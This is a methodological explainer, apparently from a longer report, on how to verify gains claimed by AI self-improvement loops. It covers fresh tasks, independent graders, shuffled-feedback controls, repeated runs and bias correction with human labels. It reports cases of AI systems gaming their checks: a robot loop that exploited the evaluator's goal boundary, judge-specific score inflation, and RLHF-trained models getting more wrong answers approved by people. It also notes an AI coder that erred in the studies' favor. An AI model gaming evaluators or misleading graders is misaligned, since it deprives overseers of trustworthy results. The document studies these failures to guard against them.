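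### Why the tasks must be new

The first model is their loop that tries 99 useless changes and accepts about four of them by chance. The loop keeps change number $i$ only if it has the highest of the $i+1$ scores so far, counting the starting system's. Each of those scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is $1/(i+1)$, and the expected number of accepted changes is

$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100}\approx 4.2.$$

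The final system's score is the highest of 100 noisy scores, which explains the false gain of 2.5 standard deviations. On a test of 400 questions with a true accuracy of 60%, one standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.6\times 0.4/400}$, or 2.4 points, so the logged gain will be about 6 points. The expected gain on new questions is zero, because the high score came from luck.

This calculation assumes the errors are independent. Loops usually test every candidate on the same questions, which makes the errors more alike and the false gain smaller. If the errors were identical, the loop would accept nothing. The effect still appears in practice. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite Athanor, an automated research system whose developers retested 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the candidate's first score was higher than the average of its later scores.

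### Why the grader must be different

New tasks don't help if the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of the judge's bias that the grader shares. It is 1 if the grader is the same judge used in the same way, and 0 if the grader's errors have nothing to do with the judge's. On average,

$$\text{audited gain} = \text{real gain} + \lambda \times \text{growth in the judge's bias}.$$

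Suppose a judge reports a gain of 20 points, of which 3 are real and 17 come from growing bias. The same judge will also report 20 points on new tasks. A grader that shares half of that bias ($\lambda = 0.5$) will report $3 + 8.5 = 11.5$ points, and only a grader that shares none of it ($\lambda = 0$) will report 3.

The developer sees the 20 and the 11.5 but doesn't know $\lambda$. If the judge reports a gain $J$ and the grader reports $A$, the real gain is

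$$\frac{A-\lambda J}{1-\lambda}.$$

With $J = 20$ and $A = 11.5$, the real gain is 11.5 points if $\lambda = 0$, 3 points if $\lambda = 0.5$ and zero if $\lambda$ is about 0.58. Distinguishing these cases requires more than additional scores from the same two graders. It requires an outside reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as software tests, a fixed set of verified labels or a panel of experts with measured agreement. If the reference measures a real gain of $G$, then $\lambda = (A-G)/(J-G)$.

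The hidden answer key in Zhou's mathematics experiment was a reference of this kind, and it allows a rough estimate of $\lambda$. Accuracy stayed flat, so the whole 22-point rise in the pass rate was judge-specific. Over the same training, the share of wrong answers that Gemma accepted rose by 16 points. Wrong answers made up 80% of the total, so if Gemma's treatment of right answers did not change, its own pass rate would have risen by about 13 points, which gives $\lambda \approx 13/22 \approx 0.6$. An audit using Gemma, a model from another developer, would therefore have shown more than half of the 22-point rise, even though accuracy had not improved.

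Choosing another model family therefore doesn't guarantee a low $\lambda$. The prompt also matters, since Zhou's judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to give its own answer first.

### Designing the check

The developers should begin by writing down what they claim, because different claims need different evidence. For example, a better final system doesn't show that the loop has become better at improving systems. To test that, Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend applying an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure to the same starting system, with the same budget. MetaRSI's developers did this and found that the original procedure added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2. Developers should also specify in the claim which version of the system counts as final, because picking the version that does best on the test would bring back the selection error that new tasks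 are meant to remove.

Next, the developers seal the test tasks, so that nobody uses them to choose changes, checkpoints or settings. They can also seal the marking criteria without being unfair, as long as the instructions state every requirement. Otherwise, a system may fail a criterion only because nobody told it about the requirement. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) examined this for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment, and found that showing them the criteria helped only with rules that the instructions left out and that failures did not reveal.

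If software can test the claimed property directly, it is usually the best grader. Otherwise, the check needs either people with enough expertise and time or an AI judge whose verdicts the developers have compared with such people's on the final system's outputs. Agreement on the starting system's outputs is not enough, because selection may have changed the outputs in ways that affect the AI judge's verdicts.

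The grader then scores outputs from the first and last systems blind. The developers remove anything that shows which system wrote each output and shuffle the two sets together. Both systems should also have the same compute limit for each answer, or the last one may win only because it used more compute.

### Running the loop with shuffled feedback

A blind comparison can show that the final system is better, but not that the judge's verdicts made it better. To test that, the developers run a control loop that makes the same number of proposals but assigns the judge's scores to them at random. They then grade the control's final system in the same way. If the main loop gains 10 points and the control gains 6, the verdicts account for about 4 of those 10 points.

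In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found large real gains from rewards decided by a coin toss. They trained a version of the open model OLMo-2 saved shortly after pre-training, the main stage of training on general text. Over 16 runs, its accuracy on mathematics problems rose by an average of 13.7 points from 13.5%. A slightly earlier version gained only 2.9 points from exactly the same responses and rewards. Mao and colleagues argue that the later model already had skills it did not reliably use, and that some of the random updates happened to strengthen them.

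*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests instead that earlier results of this kind arose because the model had already seen the test problems. On newly generated calculations, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards brought at most small and unstable gains. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues also saw gains on newly generated problems. The effect varies between models, so the control has to start from the same model as the main loop.

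Loops that revise answers without changing the model's weights also need a control. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), models had ten attempts at each problem. Compared with simply trying again, a model's own feedback changed final accuracy by −1.2 to +8.7 points, depending on the type of problem. Feedback from the best available teacher model added 9.2 to 16.6 points. Much of the improvement across attempts would therefore have happened without feedback.

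Measuring how much outputs change can't replace this control. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) gave a model irrelevant feedback after its revisions had almost stopped changing the text. The irrelevant feedback changed the output by 0.43 on the study's scale, nearly as much as relevant feedback did (0.54), but hardly improved its quality.

### Repeating the whole loop

One successful run may be a lucky one. When Mao and colleagues trained the later OLMo-2 model on responses from the earlier one, again with random rewards, the best of 16 runs gained 66.5 points to reach 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. A developer who ran the experiment once and happened to get the best run would have reported a gain that was real for that model but a poor guide to what the method usually achieves.

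The last step is therefore to rerun the whole loop from the same starting point, check each final system and report the spread. Testing one final system many times takes less work, but it measures only the noise in the test, not the differences between runs. Two runs can show that a gain was not a single accident, but estimating its typical size takes more runs.

### A worked example

Suppose the judge's pass rate rises from 60% to 80% over a run. The developers then collect 400 new outputs from the first system and 400 from the last, and people grade them blind. The graders pass 55% of the first system's outputs and 58% of the last's.

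The estimated real gain is 3 points. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{400}+\frac{0.58\times0.42}{400}}\approx 0.035,$$

so the 95% interval is $3 \pm 6.9$, or about −4 to +10 points. Even at the top of this interval, only 10 of the 20 reported points are real. At least half of the reported gain is therefore judge-specific, and the best estimate is 17 points. The check does not establish that the system improved at all.

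If the true gain were 3 points, the developers would need about 2,100 outputs from each system to get an interval that just excludes zero. Giving both systems the same tasks can narrow the interval, because tasks that both pass or both fail add no noise to the difference. If the two systems get different verdicts on only 20% of 400 shared tasks, the interval narrows to about −1 to +7 points.

### Correcting many AI scores with a few human labels

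Human grading is expensive, but the developers can combine it with the judge's cheap verdicts. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure the judge's error and then subtracts that error from the judge's average on a much larger set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for pass-or-fail verdicts:

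$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the judge's pass rate on the large set. For each of the $m$ outputs with human labels, $\hat Y_j$ is the judge's verdict and $Y_j$ is the person's, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

Suppose the judge grades 10,000 new outputs from the final system and passes 80%. On a separate 400 outputs graded by both the judge and people, the judge passes 80% and people pass 58%. The judge therefore overrates the system by 22 points, and the corrected pass rate is $80 - 22 = 58\%$. If those 400 had happened to be easy, the judge might have passed 82% of them and people 60%. The corrected rate would still be 58%, but the human grades alone would give 60%.

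The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however large it is. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out, extra AI verdicts then make the estimate more precise without adding bias. How much precision they add depends on the judge. If the judge in this example never fails an output that people would pass, the 400 human labels give about the same precision as 550 would without the judge. If the judge disagreed with people on 5% of outputs, equally often in each direction, they would give about the same precision as 1,600. A judge that disagrees with people often enough can make the estimate less precise than it would be with human labels alone.

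Correcting both systems in this way, with 10,000 AI verdicts each, narrows the interval for the real gain to between about −2 and +8 points, from between about −4 and +10, so at least 12 of the 20 reported points are judge-specific.

The human labels must include outputs from the final system. Suppose the developers measure the judge's error only at the start, where it is 5 points, and subtract that from both scores. The corrected scores are 55% and 75%, so the gain is still 20 points and still includes the false part. Another common correction uses the judge's false-positive rate, which is $5/45 = 11\%$ at the start if the judge passes every right answer. Applying that rate to the final system gives an accuracy of 77.5%, so the corrected gain is 22.5 points, which is larger than the 20-point gain in the judge's scores.

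*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a corrected estimate can remain unbiased when the labelled outputs differ from the ones under test, given an assumption about the judge that the paper calls mild and realistic. But in a self-improvement loop, the judge's error rates may change. The survey *Checking the Checkers* cites a judge that, without reference answers, correctly rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

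### A second judge may be merely different

Replacing one AI judge with another often changes the scores, but that alone doesn't show the first judge was wrong. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested judges on four sets of answers with known verdicts, and no judge was the most accurate on all four. They also found no significant difference in accuracy between successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on any of the sets they compared, so a newer judge isn't reliably better. They conclude that a changed score could mean the new judge is more accurate, has different biases or does badly on those particular tasks.

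Comparing gains instead of scores removes part of this ambiguity, because a constant difference in strictness cancels out. But the grader's bias may also run opposite to the judge's, which makes $\lambda$ negative. Suppose the judge overrates long answers and the grader underrates them, with $\lambda = -0.3$. In the example with a real gain of 3 points, the grader measures a gain of $3 - 0.3\times17 = -2.1$, so the system appears to have got worse. The rubric-free judges in the medical experiments may have had some bias of this kind, since their instructions favoured short answers.

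If two AI judges report different gains, at least one is wrong about the size of the gain, but their scores don't show which. The developers need human labels or tests to find out, and can start with the outputs on which the judges disagree. Asking the same judge repeatedly won't show which judge is wrong. In Yang and colleagues' tests, taking the majority of five verdicts from a small Qwen judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because its errors were almost the same each time.

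### People can be misled too

The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to maximize a reward that imitates human ratings. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another, programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program the model had written was correct. The graders didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

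Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 points, but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task and from 47% to 70% in the other.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the training set-up. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded convincing. When they fixed these problems in one version of the task and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

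The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence about human graders, who, in a blind test with known answers, approved more wrong answers after the training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study.

A small bias of this kind could explain the whole gain that human graders measured in the worked example. Suppose the first and last systems are both right 50% of the time, and the graders pass every right answer. If they also pass 10% of the first system's wrong answers and 16% of the last system's, the pass rates are 55% and 58%. To guard against this, the developers can include some outputs whose correctness they already know and compare the graders' error rates on the two systems. They can also give the graders more time. In Wen and colleagues' story task, the correct answers came from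 groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

### A check used for selection becomes another judge

If developers change the loop after a disappointing result and test it again on the same tasks, the check's results have begun to influence the system. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured the effect of reusing a test. A small Qwen model spent 200 rounds improving a program that classifies forest land, proposing up to eight changes per round. Each run reused one set of 2,000 or 10,000 labelled examples to decide which changes to keep. The researchers then measured each accepted change on 50,000 examples that the loop never used. Under the worst of the usual selection methods, 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement.

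Their remedy, REUSE, tells the loop only which candidate it accepted, if any, and never reveals a score. The loop can still learn from these decisions, but there are a limited number of possible sequences of decisions. With eight candidates per round and two acceptances in the first ten rounds, there are

$$\binom{10}{2}\times 8^2 = 2{,}880$$

possible histories. REUSE makes its test strict enough to cover every candidate that any of these histories could have led to. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every change it accepts in the whole run is then a real improvement in the score.

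The drawback is that small improvements go undetected. In this example, the error allowance is 5% and the versions differ on 10% of examples. By round 11, the smallest reliably detectable gain under Sun and colleagues' formula is about 2 points with 10,000 examples and 4.6 points with 2,000.

REUSE accepted no false improvements in 60 runs, but its final systems were no better than those from the simpler method of keeping the best candidate each round. With 2,000 examples, the average gains were 7.02 and 7.04 points, respectively. The simpler method's false acceptances did little harm here, and the main benefit of REUSE was a more accurate record. The reused test overstated the simpler method's final gain by 0.43 points and REUSE's by 0.05. Both errors are much smaller than the 13 to 20 points that Hu and Tang found with 16 test items.

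The scores in this experiment came from known labels. If an AI judge supplied the scores instead, REUSE's guarantee would cover only the judge's score, as the Statistical Gödel Machine's certificate does. For a human-graded check, the simplest protection is to use the tasks once, after the loop has finished, and collect new ones for the next version.

### How often developers make such checks

Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked for these checks in 90 studies in which researchers call their own systems recursively self-improving. The table shows how many studies reported the evidence each claim needs, whether or not that evidence supported the claim.

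| Claim | Evidence needed | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Test on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Gains build up over time | Independent scores at several points in the run | 27 of the 45 that claim it (60%) |
| The loop works repeatedly | Independent scores for two or more full runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| The loop gets better at improving systems | Earlier and later procedures compared from the same start, with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that claim it (15%) |

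Seventeen studies (19%) used controls such as shuffled feedback. Independent graders were also scarce in open-ended work, where they matter most. Of the 25 studies that included such work, one used only human graders for its final evaluation, four used only an AI judge, 15 combined several kinds of grader, and five had no separate evaluation.

Of the 114 studies in the full census, 24 reported gains during development that carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate evaluation. In one robotics loop, changes kept passing their tests for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary the evaluator used to decide whether it had reached its goal. In another study, a version of the method without safeguards against over-fitting had the highest development score, 92.8, but on unfamiliar tasks it stayed within a point of the system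 it started from. Most studies did not report scores that would reveal such a difference, so these cases don't show how common it is.

The figures for independent testing are probably too high, because most of them rest on the AI assistant's coding. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies and disagreed with the AI on 177 of 900 codes. A third reader, who didn't know which codes came from the AI, sided with the person in 174 of those cases. The AI tended to err in the studies' favor. It credited 66% of the sampled studies with a test on unused tasks, compared with 41% in the final codes. It also found that the stated scope went beyond what the study tested in 17% of cases, compared with 55% in the final codes.

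The researchers tightened their rules and recoded the other studies, but no person checked most of those codes individually. Among the 22 studies in the human-coded sample that call their own systems recursively self-improving, 45% tested on unused tasks and 14% audited repeated runs. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the 45% figure is wide, from about 27% to 65%.
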